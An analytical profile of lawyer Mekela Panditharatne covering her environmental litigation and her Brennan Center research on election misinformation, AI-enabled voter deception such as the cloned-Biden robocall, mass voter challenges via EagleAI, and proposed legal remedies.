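# Mekela Panditharatne: legal career and work at the Brennan Center

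## Education and environmental law practice

Mekela Panditharatne is an American lawyer who works on elections at the Brennan Center for Justice, an institute at New York University School of Law. She writes about how false information can keep people from voting and, more recently, about how artificial intelligence adds to that problem and how lawmakers could respond. She came to this work from environmental law, where two of her early projects also concerned what governments tell the public. She disputed an official statistic on safe drinking water in Puerto Rico and worked on a case in Texas about pollution notices that many residents could not read.

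The Brennan Center opened in 1995 and is named after former US Supreme Court justice William J. Brennan Jr. It describes itself as part think tank and part advocacy group, and its staff publish research, propose legislation and go to court. It also calls itself nonpartisan, though journalists and critics usually describe it as liberal or progressive. Panditharatne's policy papers there are therefore advocacy as well as research.

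Four terms recur in her later work. Misinformation is false information, whether or not the person spreading it knows it is false. Disinformation is false information spread with intent to deceive. Generative AI produces new text, images, audio or video. A deepfake is a synthetic or altered recording or image that convincingly shows something that did not happen.

### Yale and the Natural Resources Defense Council

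Most public information about her early career comes from two short, undated biographies, one on the Brennan Center's website and one at Just Security, an online law and policy journal that lists her as a guest author. Neither gives a year for any degree or job.

She holds a J.D. from Yale Law School, where, according to the Brennan Center, she was an editor on the Yale Journal on Regulation. The journal covers the law on how government agencies make and apply rules, and all three Earthjustice matters below fall in that field. In each, her side argued that an agency had done less than a statute required. Neither biography gives her year of graduation or her education before law school.

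The first post after Yale listed in her Brennan Center biography is a fellowship from Equal Justice Works, a nonprofit that helps lawyers start public interest careers. Each fellow designs a legal project with a host organization, and one or more sponsors back the project. The University of Wisconsin Law School advises its students that applicants have to find the host first. The host currently receives up to $66,500 a year for two years towards the fellow's salary, though the terms may have been different in her year.

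Panditharatne worked at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a large environmental group, from before Hurricane Maria hit Puerto Rico in September 2017 until at least March 2018. The Brennan Center says she helped lead NRDC's work on the island after the hurricane and contributed to its efforts against drinking water pollution nationwide.

The Puerto Rico work began with a report that NRDC and two local groups released in May 2017. It found that in 2015 water systems serving 99.5 percent of the population had violated the Safe Drinking Water Act, the federal law on tap water. NRDC's *99.5 Percent of Puerto Rico's Population Served from Drinking Water Systems* shows that the most common violations were failures to test the water or to report problems. Systems with unlawful levels of contaminants or inadequate treatment served 69.4 percent of residents, according to NRDC's summary,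 which was still the worst record of any state or territory.

A companion study, NRDC's *Threats on Tap*, did the same for the whole country and found violations at systems serving nearly 77 million people. NRDC lists Kristi Pullen Fedinick, Mae Wu and Erik Olson as its authors. Interviewed for *Time for an Upgrade* (Estes, 2018), a water industry magazine article, Panditharatne described the study as work by "my colleagues and I", and she spoke of the Puerto Rico report in similar terms. Her exact contribution to either report is unknown.

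By December 2017, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) was reporting that 95 percent of Puerto Ricans had access to potable water. In *FEMA says most of Puerto Rico has potable water*, a Washington Post opinion piece, Panditharatne (2017) responded that this was impossible. She argued that if more than two thirds of residents were getting water that failed health standards in 2015, a system that the hurricane had since damaged could hardly be supplying safe water to nearly everyone.

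She also discussed electricity, since treatment plants and pumps depend on the grid and 34 percent of the territory still had no power. Daily Kos' *FEMA lies about drinking water in Puerto Rico* (2017) reproduces a passage in which she explained that plants were running on generators and that the water stopped when these failed. The pipes were also in poor condition. Puerto Rico Report's *How’s the Water in Puerto Rico?* cites her figure that up to half the water leaked away before it reached anyone. She argued that the FEMA number was itself harmful because it hid how much damage needed repair.

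Much of the disagreement is about what "potable" means. She told Estes two months later that FEMA had taken its number from the Puerto Rican government's count of restored water service, whereas under federal law potable water generally means water that meets safety standards. Water service can be restored without the water meeting those standards. This point holds up better than the comparison with 2015, since a system that violated a health standard that year did not necessarily deliver unsafe water every day.

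Tests after the storm provided better evidence. NRDC's *New Data*, a post filed under her name, reviews results that the island's health department collected in October and November 2017. Systems serving more than 2.3 million people had at least one sample that tested positive for E. coli or for coliform bacteria, a sign that disinfection may be failing. Forty-two cities had a positive coliform result and five had one for E. coli. The post notes that one bad sample at one site does not put everyone on the system at risk, and that coliforms do not prove that anything dangerous is in the water.

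In March 2018, just back from Puerto Rico, she discussed coal ash on the news program Democracy Now! According to the transcript in Truthout's *Toxic Coal Ash Is Being Dumped in Puerto Rico*, she described a five-story pile of ash in the town of Guayama and explained that wind can carry the dust away and rain can wash contaminants into the groundwater. She said residents feared leaching after the hurricane, but did not claim that anyone had measured it. She wanted federal money for water systems and for securing the ash sites.

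The program's host also mentioned her recent New York Times article, "Puerto Rico Needs More Than Bandages". Together, the two biographies add CNN Opinion, NBC News, the Boston Globe and Time to the list of outlets. According to both, her writing has entered the Congressional Record, the published proceedings of Congress, but neither identifies the piece.

### Earthjustice

She then moved to Earthjustice, a nonprofit that litigates for environmental and community groups. The dates of that job are also missing, but her name appears in the Line 3 case, which began in December 2020 and suggests roughly when she worked there. The Brennan Center biography highlights three matters. Her side lost the first in the trial court, the second is harder to trace, and the third ended in a settlement and a change to state rules.

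Enbridge, a Canadian company, wanted to replace sections of Line 3, a pipeline that carries tar sands oil across Minnesota. It needed a permit from the US Army Corps of Engineers, which controls the dumping of dredged and fill material into rivers and wetlands. The Corps issued the permit in November 2020. On 24 December, the Red Lake Band of Chippewa Indians and the White Earth Band of Ojibwe sued in federal court in Washington, together with the Indigenous environmental group Honor the Earth and the Sierra Club. The Red Lake Band of Chippewa Indians' *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2020) refers to a "so-called" replacement. The plaintiffs alleged that the project would almost double the line's capacity, according to the case history in The Climate Litigation Database's *Red Lake Band of Chippewa Indians v. U.S. Army Corps of Engineers*.

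The plaintiffs' main claims rested on two statutes. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of a decision before making it, and the Clean Water Act requires the Corps to consider whether a permit serves the public interest. The plaintiffs argued that the Corps' review was far too narrow. Because its permit enabled Enbridge to build and run the pipeline, they said, the Corps had to count the climate damage from the oil, which they put in the hundreds of billions of dollars. They also wanted it to assess the risks to tribal resources, including water and wetlands.

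To halt construction immediately, the plaintiffs had to show irreparable harm and that they were likely to win. Star Tribune's *Lawsuit seeks to halt Line 3 pipeline, alleging faulty approval process* described this standard as one that could be difficult to meet. In February 2021, the court found that they had shown neither. The list of updates in Earthjustice's *Defending Minnesota Waterways From the Dangerous Line 3 Pipeline* indicates that Enbridge was ready to start the flow of oil by the end of September 2021.

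In its final ruling, on 7 October 2022, the court sided with the Corps and Enbridge. It held that emissions from the oil were "too far attenuated" from the construction work in water that the Corps had authorized. The Corps could therefore confine its study to the effects of that work, and its public interest review did not have to cover the climate consequences of the whole project. In Earthjustice's *Federal Judge Refuses to Overturn Approval of Dirty Line 3 Pipeline*, one of the plaintiffs' lawyers objected that the possible effects on treaty rights to hunt, fish and gather had been ignored. Another mentioned discussing an appeal with the clients. The Climate Litigation Database lists nothing after the October ruling.

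Panditharatne is listed as one of five Earthjustice lawyers for the plaintiffs in *Red Lake Band of Chippewa Indians v. USACE* (2022), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. She appeared *pro hac vice*, meaning the court admitted her for this case alone. The list of counsel does not show who wrote which brief or whether she was still at Earthjustice when the court ruled.

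Both biographies list Panditharatne as counsel for the NAACP in a lawsuit seeking stronger federal standards on lead in drinking water, but neither names the case. The description fits a suit that Earthjustice brought against the Environmental Protection Agency in January 2021 for the NAACP, the Sierra Club, United Parents Against Lead and the Newburgh Clean Water Project, though this match is inferred from the client, the subject and the law firm.

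The lawsuit challenged revisions to the Lead and Copper Rule that EPA published under the Safe Drinking Water Act in the last days of the first Trump administration. Common Dreams (2021) carried the challengers' announcement on 15 January. According to Earthjustice's *EPA Challenged for Shirking Duty to Protect Communities from Lead*, they objected that the revisions would greatly slow the replacement of lead pipes and let small utilities avoid replacing them even when lead stayed above the level that calls for action. Earthjustice's *Impacted Communities’ Input is Critical to Address Nation’s Lead Problem* adds that EPA had not tied the duty to act to any health-based standard. In court, according to Public Citizen's *Newburgh Clean Water Project v. EPA*, the challengers argued that EPA had acted arbitrarily because it did not adequately explain why it had rejected stronger measures.

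Her biographies do not report how the suit ended. EPA later strengthened the standards through a new rule, issued in October 2024, that requires utilities to replace most lead pipes within ten years and lowers the level of lead at which they must act, according to Earthjustice's *Lead and Copper Rule*. The American Water Works Association, a utilities' group, challenged the rule in court that December, arguing that the ten-year deadline is unworkable. EPA has since asked the judges to uphold the rule, which the Environmental Policy Innovation Center welcomed in *EPA Is Right To Defend the Lead and Copper Rule Improvements*. It is unclear how much the 2021 lawsuit contributed to the new rule.

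**Language access in Texas.** The Brennan Center gives her the largest role in the third matter, as lead counsel. It began on 12 November 2019, when Earthjustice filed the *Complaint Under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964* (2019) with EPA and the Justice Department for Texas Environmental Justice Advocacy Services (t.e.j.a.s.) and Sierra Club. Title VI bars recipients of federal money from discriminating by race, color or national origin. The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality, which issues the state's pollution permits, received $59.54 million from EPA in the 2018 fiscal year.

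The complaint concerned a gap in the commission's rules. A company seeking a permit often had to publish its first two notices in Spanish as well as English, but no rule required a translated notice of the public meeting, where residents could question the project, or an interpreter at the meeting. In the Houston zip code that includes Manchester, a neighborhood beside a refinery and the ship channel, 46.7 percent of people spoke English less than very well, compared with 14.1 percent in Texas as a whole. The groups listed meetings across the state that had been announced only in English, the most recent of which was about a refinery in Port Arthur and had taken place seven weeks earlier.

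t.e.j.a.s. and Sierra Club did not need to show that anyone in Austin disliked Spanish speakers. Their theory was disparate impact: a rule that is neutral on its face can still break the law if its burden falls on one group and a fairer alternative exists. The commission's own practice helped them here. By requiring Spanish for the earlier notices, it had shown that it knew who lived near these plants.

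EPA opened an investigation in December 2019 and settled it on 4 November 2020. The commission's commitments included a public participation plan, a language access plan and community meetings in Manchester and nearby Pasadena. According to EPA's settlement letter (2020), the agreement was not an admission of a violation by Texas, and EPA made no finding on whether one had occurred.

The rules changed through a separate petition, which the two groups had filed with the commission on the same day as the complaint. The commission adopted new rules in August 2021. In its report to the state legislature, TCEQ (2023) treats the petition as distinct from the civil rights case, while Earthjustice's *Texas Expanding Language Access for Decisions involving Pollution Permits* credits both filings. The two were at least connected, since the settlement with EPA included meetings on the pending rules.

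For permit applications complete from May 2022 onwards, the rules provide for interpretation at public meetings, translation of more documents and a plain-language summary of each project. The translation rules still usually apply only where the nearest elementary or middle school must offer bilingual education, although the commission's executive director can now order translation elsewhere. TCEQ also reported using machine translation, checked by fluent staff, for its replies to public comments. The Brennan Center's statement that she succeeded in "guaranteeing the right" of immigrant communities to take part is a somewhat generous description of a real change in procedure.

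That biography is the only source for her title of lead counsel. Three other Earthjustice lawyers signed the 2019 complaint: Isabel Segarra Treviño, Seth Johnson and Lisa Fuhrmann. Segarra Treviño had left by the time The Texas Tribune quoted Panditharatne on the commission's language plan, so Panditharatne may have taken over at a later stage, but no public document shows whether she did. The case outlasted her time at Earthjustice by several years. EPA continued to monitor the commission until 23 April 2026, when the head of its civil rights office, Hunt (2026), informed Texas in *Closure of EPA Complaint No. 02NO-20-R6* that it had met its commitments under the agreement.

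## Joining the Brennan Center and the 2022 report on election misinformation

Panditharatne had left Earthjustice for the Brennan Center by August 2022, though no public source gives her starting date. That month the center published *Information Gaps and Misinformation in the 2022 Elections* (2022) with First Draft, a nonprofit that studied false information online and trained journalists to deal with it. The report's author notes are the earliest dated record of her in the job, and they describe her as counsel in the Elections and Government Program, which works on election security and administration.

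Univision's *Latino voters at high risk for misinformation in midterm elections* (2022), an opinion piece she wrote before that November's vote, places her in the center's "Democracy Program" instead. It lists almost the same duties, so this is probably another name for the same post. Fronteras Desk's radio interview *How artificial intelligence could impact this year’s elections* (2024) still introduces her as counsel. She was senior counsel by February 2025, according to the author notes in the Brennan Center's *An Agenda to Strengthen U.S. Democracy in the Age of AI*.

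The undated biography on the Brennan Center website lists her only as "counsel", so it is probably older. Her Just Security author page describes her as "a lawyer" in the program, which does not establish her exact title. No later dated source confirms that she still holds the senior post, so her position in late 2026 is uncertain.

The cover of the 2022 report credits only the two organizations, but the last page lists five authors: Panditharatne and Ruby Edlin for the Brennan Center, and Rory Smith, Keenan Chen and Shaydanay Urbani for First Draft. Panditharatne is listed first, out of alphabetical order, which suggests she played a leading part, but nothing shows who drafted which passage. According to the endnotes, First Draft monitored social media and analyzed headlines, while the Brennan Center interviewed election officials and supplied its own counts of new voting laws. The Spanish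 edition, *Desinformación y falta de información en las elecciones de 2022* (2022), gives the publication date as 2 August.

### How an information gap works

An information gap occurs when many people want to know something but too little reliable information is available. First Draft developed the idea in 2020 under the name "data deficits", and Panditharatne and her coauthors applied it to voting.

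The process starts when a state changes a rule, such as the deadline for returning a mail ballot, and voters look for the new procedure. If the election office has published nothing clear, or the answer is hard to find, they may rely on a neighbor who has misread the law or an activist who has invented a restriction to keep people from voting. The same lack of clear information can produce both misinformation and disinformation, and a voter who believes either may lose the chance to vote.

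The report's main precedent is the 2020 election. During the pandemic, many states expanded voting by mail faster than officials could explain it, and Donald Trump and others spread false claims that it would lead to widespread fraud. The Brennan Center and First Draft describe a loop in which the false claims helped motivate new restrictions on voting, the restrictions confused voters, and some people took the restrictions as proof that the fraud had been real.

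The 2022 report presents information gaps as only part of the misinformation problem. That is sensible, because a shortage of facts cannot explain why people reject accurate answers that are easy to find. For example, belief that the 2020 election was stolen persisted long after officials had rebutted it.

### The evidence for 2022

At least 18 states had passed 34 laws restricting access to voting since the beginning of 2021. A later Brennan Center count put the number that would make it harder to vote in the midterms at 33 or more, in 20 states. Many of the laws changed details that regular voters would assume they already knew:

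- Georgia cut the period for requesting a mail ballot from almost six months to less than three. It also reduced the drop boxes in Atlanta's four core counties from 111 to an estimated 23.
- Arizona had given voters up to five business days after an election to fix a mail ballot with a missing signature. The new deadline was 7 p.m. on Election Day.
- Arkansas required absentee ballots to arrive by the Friday before the election.
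- Iowa barred its secretary of state from sending out ballot applications that voters had not requested. He had mailed about two million before the 2020 general election.

In 2021 alone, at least 25 states also passed a total of 62 laws that expanded access to voting. The 2022 report acknowledges that these laws could cause confusion too, and its own example from 2020 was an expansion. It concentrates on restrictions because of the pace and scope of the new laws, and because voters may mistake a restriction for a response to real fraud. Another reason, which the report does not give, is that a voter who misunderstands a restriction may lose their vote, while one who overlooks a new convenience can usually still vote the old way.

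To see whether falsehoods were concentrated on the changed rules, First Draft analyzed the headlines of 2,258 articles about voting that prominent right-wing outlets published between February and December 2021. Voter ID and mail ballots were notable themes, and the articles on them often contained misleading descriptions. The endnote gives no percentages, and the analysis did not measure what readers believed.

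According to the 2022 report, new voters and newly naturalized citizens have particular difficulty checking rumors because they have little experience of American elections. The report adds that newly registered voters are most likely to be Latino, and that false claims in Spanish in 2020 included reports that immigration agents would patrol polling places. Its demographic evidence is fairly narrow, since it comes from the 20 counties with the highest proportion of newly registered voters between 2016 and 2020 and relies on a commercial data company's estimates of each voter's ethnicity. The report gives no figure for how many new citizens encountered or believed a false claim.

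Threats to election officials matter to the argument because these officials are normally the best source of accurate answers. In a Brennan Center poll, one in five local election officials said they were likely to leave before the 2024 presidential election. Nearly one in three knew an election worker who had left at least partly because of threats, intimidation or fears for their safety, and three in five worried that threats would make it harder to recruit and keep staff. Across 14 counties in southwestern Ohio, a quarter of election directors or their deputies had already left by mid-2021. The one-in-five figure reflects only intent, and the Ohio figure does not separate people who left because of threats from people who simply retired.

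According to the 2022 report, there had been at least 17 known breaches or attempted breaches of voting systems since the 2020 election, some involving election officials. In Colorado, a county clerk testified that he had copied everything on the county's election server and given the data to two lawyers. People who denied the 2020 result were also seeking control of election offices. At least one had entered the race for secretary of state, the official who often oversees a state's elections, in two thirds of the 27 states that were electing one.

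### Texas and Los Angeles County

The longest piece of evidence is a comparison of the March 2022 Texas primary and Los Angeles County's September 2021 vote on recalling California's governor, Gavin Newsom.

Texas had previously checked mail ballots by comparing signatures. A 2021 law required voters to write down a driver's license number or part of their Social Security number, which had to match the county's records. The law also made it a crime for officials to "solicit" mail ballots, and was worded broadly enough to cover some of their routine outreach. Officials had promoted mail voting on social media, in nursing homes and while registering people door to door. Some cut back on this when voters most needed the new rules explained. The secretary of state's office gave counties little guidance, and officials in some of the largest counties did not know they should use state databases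 to check the numbers on ballot applications.

First Draft saw searches in Texas about registration, early voting and mail ballots begin to pick up in late January. But queries on Google and YouTube about the new ID rule returned few good results from Texas officials, and nearly all the instructional videos came from unofficial sources. The two videos cited are from the League of Women Voters of Texas and WFAA, a television station, so reputable outsiders were filling at least some of the gap in official information.

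Texas rejected 12.4 percent of mail ballots in the primary, compared with less than 1 percent in the 2020 general election. This is the increase of "more than 1,100 percent" that Panditharatne later repeated for Univision. According to the report, roughly 40 percent of early ballots in Dallas, Tarrant and Denton counties had also failed by 18 January, but the headline of the CBS story it cites refers to ballot applications, which come earlier in the process.

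The rise in rejections is large enough to be meaningful even though it compares a primary with a general election, but its cause is less clear. A stricter ID rule would have produced more rejections even if every voter had received a clear leaflet about it, and the report attributes the result to both the rule and the limits on outreach. A missing number on a ballot also isn't evidence that anyone had heard a falsehood. The report's evidence of misinformation itself is a few Twitter comments from the day of the primary, when staff shortages closed some polling places. Some users claimed that officials were deliberately stopping Democrats from voting, and others that Democrats were stealing the election.

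The Brennan Center was also suing Texas over this law. Much of the account of lost outreach comes from declarations that Harris County's elections administrator and another witness submitted in *Longoria v. Paxton* to support an injunction. These declarations are one side's evidence, though that does not make the account wrong.

In Los Angeles County, the problem was an unfamiliar recall ballot. California had held only one previous recall election for governor, and the ballot had two questions: whether to remove Newsom, and which of 46 candidates should replace him. Before the vote, the county ran a campaign to teach voters how to fill in the ballot, with videos in several languages, and publicized it through media outlets. During the vote, it ran an online tip line and telephone support for problems at drop boxes, and its staff monitored social media for misunderstandings. According to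 the report, the election passed with "remarkably little controversy".

Most of this comes from one conversation with two members of the county's election staff, who naturally thought their work had helped. An ABC News story supports the claim that the county's messages drew substantial engagement on Twitter. The comparison with Texas is also uneven, since Los Angeles voters faced an unfamiliar ballot while Texans faced a new rule that could void their votes. The county's work is a useful example of good practice, but the comparison cannot show how much that work contributed to the calm.

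The study as a whole has the same limit. It uses laws, polls, press reports and search results to identify where misinformation was likely to appear, but it does not estimate how many people stayed home because of it. Measuring an effect on turnout would have required comparing similar voters who had and had not come across a false claim, or similar counties with and without a campaign like the one in Los Angeles.

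### Recommendations

Much of the report's advice is about "prebunking", or answering voters' questions before others answer them falsely. The report recommends that election officials time their campaigns to what voters are asking, since questions about how to register give way to questions about where to vote. It also advises officials to maintain a page of frequently asked questions, make short videos and consider a page that rebuts common rumors without linking to them. Officials should build contacts with journalists, community groups and candidates of all parties in advance, so that an accurate explanation can spread quickly when a machine breaks down. The report also recommends materials in voters' preferred languages, a concern Panditharatne had already pursued in the Texas language-access matter.

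The 2022 report recommends that journalists cover confusing rule changes before the election and explain that slow counts and small glitches are normal. When they report on a falsehood, they should use a "no-follow" link, which avoids raising the false page in search results. *Multiple Threats Converge to Heighten Disinformation Risks to This Year’s US Elections* (Just Security, 2024), listed on Panditharatne's author page, repeats much of this advice and calls for more outreach to new voters and new citizens.

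The report recommends that internet companies promote official accounts, slow the spread of false claims and send corrections to people whom disinformation has targeted. They should also publish their rules before election season, so that enforcement looks less partisan, and train officials to make their pages easier to find through search engines. The report advises members of the public to make a plan to vote, check the current rules with their local election office, and look for context before believing or sharing an alarming claim. Community groups can help with this because many people trust them more than they trust institutions.

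The report's evidence that prebunking works comes from three studies of misinformation about Covid-19 and its vaccines, which offer no comparable test on voters. Prebunking was also awkward to apply in Texas, where the law had made some outreach legally risky for the officials who were supposed to do it. Journalists and community groups could take over part of that work, but they could not issue official guidance.

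### Latino voters and the midterms

In her Univision piece, Panditharatne argued that Latino voters faced exceptionally high risks from election misinformation because many were new voters or new citizens, who have more trouble telling a real rule from a false one, and because legislators had aimed restrictive laws at their growing voting power. She retold the Texas and Los Angeles cases and urged officials to work with messengers local communities trust.

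In the piece, she overstated her evidence when she wrote that Latinos were the largest share of newly registered voters in the nation, since the analysis behind the report covered 20 counties. The Texas example also supports her argument less well than it first appears. Texans can vote by mail only if they are 65 or older or meet one of a few other conditions, such as illness or disability, so many of those who lost their ballots were probably experienced voters. She gave Univision readers no figures on how many of these voters were Latino. More surprisingly, she left out the report's material on false claims in Spanish and its advice about translation, which were the parts most directly related to her subject.

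The Brennan Center's *Midterm Monitor Analysis* (2022), published four days before the midterm elections, compared social media conversations in English and Spanish. It found differences between them, as well as numerous false claims of fraud.

The election went better than the warnings might have suggested. A week after polling day, Waldman (2022) called it "smooth, fair, and calm" in *The Briefing*, his newsletter as the Brennan Center's president. False claims still circulated. The Brennan Center's *3 Lessons on Misinformation in the Midterms Spread on Social Media* (2023) describes how a printing fault disrupted about one in four polling places in Maricopa County, Arizona, and led to a wave of accusations about voting machines. One video of a poll worker promoting them drew 4.5 million views in less than a day.

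This fits the idea of an information gap, since something unexpected happened and rumors spread before many people had heard the explanation. But a broken process caused the gap, and the rumors drew on old stories about machines, mail ballots and dead voters. The analysts found that a large share of the misinformation repeated themes from 2020, and their account barely mentions new voting laws. However, they tracked candidates, media outlets, pundits and foreign state accounts, so they would have missed most of the private confusion over deadlines and ID numbers that Panditharatne and her coauthors had worried about.

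## Writing on AI, disinformation and voter suppression, 2023 and 2024

OpenAI released ChatGPT three weeks after the 2022 midterms, and Panditharatne soon began writing about how such tools might affect elections. On 13 June 2023 the Brennan Center published *How AI Puts Elections at Risk*, which focuses on disinformation in the 2024 presidential campaign. She wrote it with Noah Giansiracusa, an assistant professor of mathematics at Bentley University.

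### The 2023 essay

Panditharatne and Giansiracusa began with a video that spread online shortly before Chicago's mayoral primary in February 2023 and drew thousands of views. In it, a voice resembling that of candidate Paul Vallas said that in his day nobody would have minded a police officer killing 17 or 18 people. They said only that the video was likely a product of generative AI, and gave no evidence that it had changed any votes.

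They argued that elections are especially vulnerable because language models work best when they produce something similar to their training data. American election falsehoods tend to repeat, as they did in the 2022 midterms, so a model trained on much of the web has plenty of examples to imitate. This is plausible, but they did not consider whether the years of rebuttals in the same data might help a chatbot answer voters correctly.

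The clearest change they expected was that influence operations would become cheaper. In 2016, Russian state-linked organizations employed hundreds of people and had a budget of more than a million dollars a month to influence the presidential election. With generative AI, a similar operation would need a fraction of the staff. It would also be harder to spot, since a language model could correct the mistranslations and misused idioms that had exposed some of the Russian posts.

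Propagandists could also flood a platform with posts to make a fringe claim look popular, or run chatbots that tailor their conversations to each voter. In 2019, a researcher used a predecessor of ChatGPT to fool Idaho officials with comments from invented constituents. Chatbots could mislead voters even without anyone intending it, because they sometimes invent facts and cite articles that do not exist.

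Panditharatne and Giansiracusa also worried that fakes make genuine evidence easier to dismiss, a problem known as the "liar's dividend". In 2018 the president of Gabon spent months abroad for medical treatment, and his government released a video to prove he was alive. Opponents dismissed it as a forgery. The video was probably real, but the accusation was believable because convincing fakes had become possible.

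Much of this was prediction. Their recent American examples show that people were already making and sharing political fakes. A fake video of President Biden announcing a military draft, for example, led to a misleading tweet with over 8 million views. But most of these fakes attributed invented statements to politicians, and few concerned the voting rules that Panditharatne had written about in 2022.

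The essay proposes safeguards for several groups:

- The executive branch would choose a lead agency for AI in elections, help election offices respond to deepfakes and support research on detecting them.
- The Federal Election Commission would make sure its disclosure rules cover paid influencers and paid promotion of online content.
- AI developers would filter out election falsehoods and make their products harder to use for mass campaigns.
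- Social media companies would verify election officials' accounts, label deepfakes that could influence elections and remove coordinated bots.
- Congress and the states would consider watermarks, proof of safety before release, limits on the most harmful content and outside audits of AI used to run elections.

Panditharatne and Giansiracusa presented the laws as options for debate and did not rank them. They acknowledged a weakness in the laws, since anyone who downloads an open model can remove its safeguards, but they replied that huge numbers of people would keep using commercial apps, which regulators can reach. Regulating those apps would protect ordinary voters who ask them questions, but a determined propagandist would have good reason to choose an open model.

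### Deception by robocall

The essay announced further Brennan Center work on voter suppression, and *Preparing to Fight AI-Backed Voter Suppression* followed on 16 April 2024. Common Dreams quotes a sentence from this brief and credits it to Panditharatne. In it, she described how AI could help keep eligible people from voting by deceiving them and by making it easier to challenge their registrations in bulk.

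Deceiving voters is an old practice that does not require AI. On the day of the 2020 Texas presidential primary, robocalls told people that voting was the next day. Panditharatne's main example of what AI adds is a call that thousands of voters received two days before New Hampshire's primary on 23 January 2024. A voice that sounded like Biden's told them to save their vote for November, although people who vote in a primary can still vote in the general election. Biden was not on the ballot, so the call also worked against a campaign to write in his name.

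Panditharatne called the AI robocalls mimicking Biden the first known use of AI voice cloning at significant scale to deter American voters. The audio reportedly cost $1 and took less than 20 minutes to make. Steven Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, testified that he had paid a New Orleans magician $150 for the recording, according to Ramer's Associated Press report, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*. Kramer had been working for Dean Phillips, a congressman running against Biden, but he admitted acting without Phillips's knowledge, according to the law firm Perkins Coie.

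In February 2024, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) clarified that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under existing robocall law. Panditharatne's account of the change is more precise than that of Common Dreams, which described it as a ban. Callers can still use a cloned voice if the recipient has given prior consent, and voters can easily consent to political robocalls without realizing it. Political robocalls to landlines do not require prior consent, even if the voice is AI-generated. This gap leaves older voters more exposed because Americans over 65 are disproportionately likely to use landlines.

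She wanted lawmakers to close the landline gap and require clear notice of AI use before anyone consents to such calls. She also proposed that phone carriers and manufacturers screen calls for cloned voices. A consent rule would probably not stop someone already willing to impersonate a president, but it might have more effect on the companies that carry the calls, which have more to lose. Lingo Telecom, which transmitted the New Hampshire calls, agreed to pay $1 million in a settlement that August.

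### Mass voter challenges and EagleAI

Most states let private citizens formally challenge a registered voter's eligibility. Before the 2022 midterms, activists searching for fraud compared voter rolls with change-of-address records, property tax data and online maps, and challenged voters whose records did not match. In Georgia, a handful of activists challenged nearly 100,000 registrations. Panditharatne's February 2024 article for Just Security describes a Georgia county where one group challenged 37,000 of about 562,000 registered voters. Officials had to check thousands of these challenges in the months before the election. Across the state, some homeless people and people with health conditions had to defend their registrations quickly or lose them.

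A mismatch between two lists is weak evidence. A voter in the change-of-address records may be away temporarily, live with someone who has moved, or share a name with someone who has. Even a program that wrongly flagged only one voter in a hundred would produce about 5,600 false matches in a county of that size.

EagleAI is software that automates voter challenges. It compares voter rolls with sources such as scraped obituaries, business addresses, land use codes and prison data, and flags registrations that look suspicious. Activists can then fill in a challenge form with a few clicks and store it in the software until the last permitted filing day, which leaves officials little time for review. The Brennan Center later reported that one county election board voted in December 2023 to buy EagleAI to help flag voters on its own rolls. The same tool could therefore be used both in making a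 challenge and in judging it.

It is unclear how much of this is AI. EagleAI's makers advertised "the use of AI", and in April Panditharatne described it as "seemingly" driven by AI algorithms. In July she and her colleague Alice Clapman reported in the Brennan Center's *Four New Initiatives Driving Mass Voter Challenges* (2024) that EagleAI's founder had made conflicting statements about whether it used AI. He had also acknowledged that its sources were less reliable than those of the Electronic Registration Information Center, through which states share protected data such as encrypted Social Security numbers.

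The faults they found come from poor data and loose matching, and would exist without AI. Activists had filed their challenges in 2022 with much simpler methods. EagleAI mainly adds speed and an appearance of expertise. Georgia's elections director complained that it presented inaccurate conclusions as evidence of wrongdoing.

Panditharatne's main proposal was to require that private challenges rest on firsthand knowledge that a voter may be ineligible. This would rule out all challenges based on database matching, whether or not the software uses AI. She also wanted states to reject challenges sent by bots and have staff review every removal decided with the help of AI. Officials could still use database matching to find outdated entries, subject to standards for accuracy and data quality.

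In *Artificial Intelligence and Elections* (March 2024), the NewDEAL Forum, a group that works with state and local officials, recommended restricting frivolous challenges, particularly those made with AI tools. The group thanked Panditharatne, four secretaries of state and a New York legislator for sharing insights on the subject.

In 2026, Common Dreams reported Brennan Center research finding that the vast majority of mass challenges to voter registrations do not lead to inappropriate purges, because of election workers and federal legal protections. But even a failed challenge takes up officials' time and may force a voter to prove their eligibility.

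### What a chatbot developer has to know

Panditharatne's most technical proposal concerns what a person must know to be punished for deceiving voters. The Deceptive Practices and Voter Intimidation Prevention Act, a bill in Congress, would apply to anyone who, in the 60 days before a federal election, knowingly spreads false claims about when, where or how to vote, with the intent to prevent or deter voting. Kansas, Minnesota and Virginia have similar laws.

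A developer who wants to reduce turnout in a city could train a chatbot on invented election calendars, make it look like a voter help line and put it online in October. If it told a woman that Tuesday's election was on Wednesday, she would arrive a day late and lose her vote.

The claim about the election date was false, and the developer intended to keep people from voting. But the chatbot may have given thousands of people different dates, and he never saw its conversation with this woman, so he did not know what it had told her. If the law requires him to have known that this particular claim was false, he might escape liability.

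Panditharatne proposed that lawmakers state that deceptive practices laws cover developing AI tools and intentionally distributing them, and that they change the knowledge requirement so that a developer need only know the tool is designed to produce false claims. The man in the example would then be liable because he built the chatbot for that purpose, while a company whose general-purpose chatbot accidentally gave the wrong date would not. The Brennan Center's 2025 agenda repeats the proposal and explicitly limits it to developers who intended to suppress votes.

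The gap in current law may be smaller than the example suggests. Panditharatne acknowledged that existing laws could cover some of this conduct. A court might also decide that someone who trained a chatbot on false dates knew its answers would be false. Her amendment would avoid that argument, but it would not make the developer's purpose much easier to prove. Prosecutors would still need evidence such as training data, instructions or messages, and she noted that some earlier schemes had gone unpunished because intent was difficult to prove.

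She also proposed restricting deepfakes that might deter people from voting without misstating a voting rule, such as a fabricated video of an emergency at a polling place. The restrictions would cover false images and audio of damaged voting machines or of officials blocking voters, if someone created or spread them in the 60 days before an election to prevent people from voting. They would also cover fakes made with Photoshop. She expected such content to receive less free speech protection than deepfakes about candidates.

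### AI's persuasive power and the wider threat

Panditharatne wrote that AI's effect on voter suppression in 2024 remained unclear. She argued that it would not overcome partisanship or people's tendency to believe what suits them, and that access to reliable information would still matter. She cited a study that cast doubt on the ability of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, to tailor messages to particular groups. She acknowledged that evidence of foreign influence operations changing recent American election results was limited.

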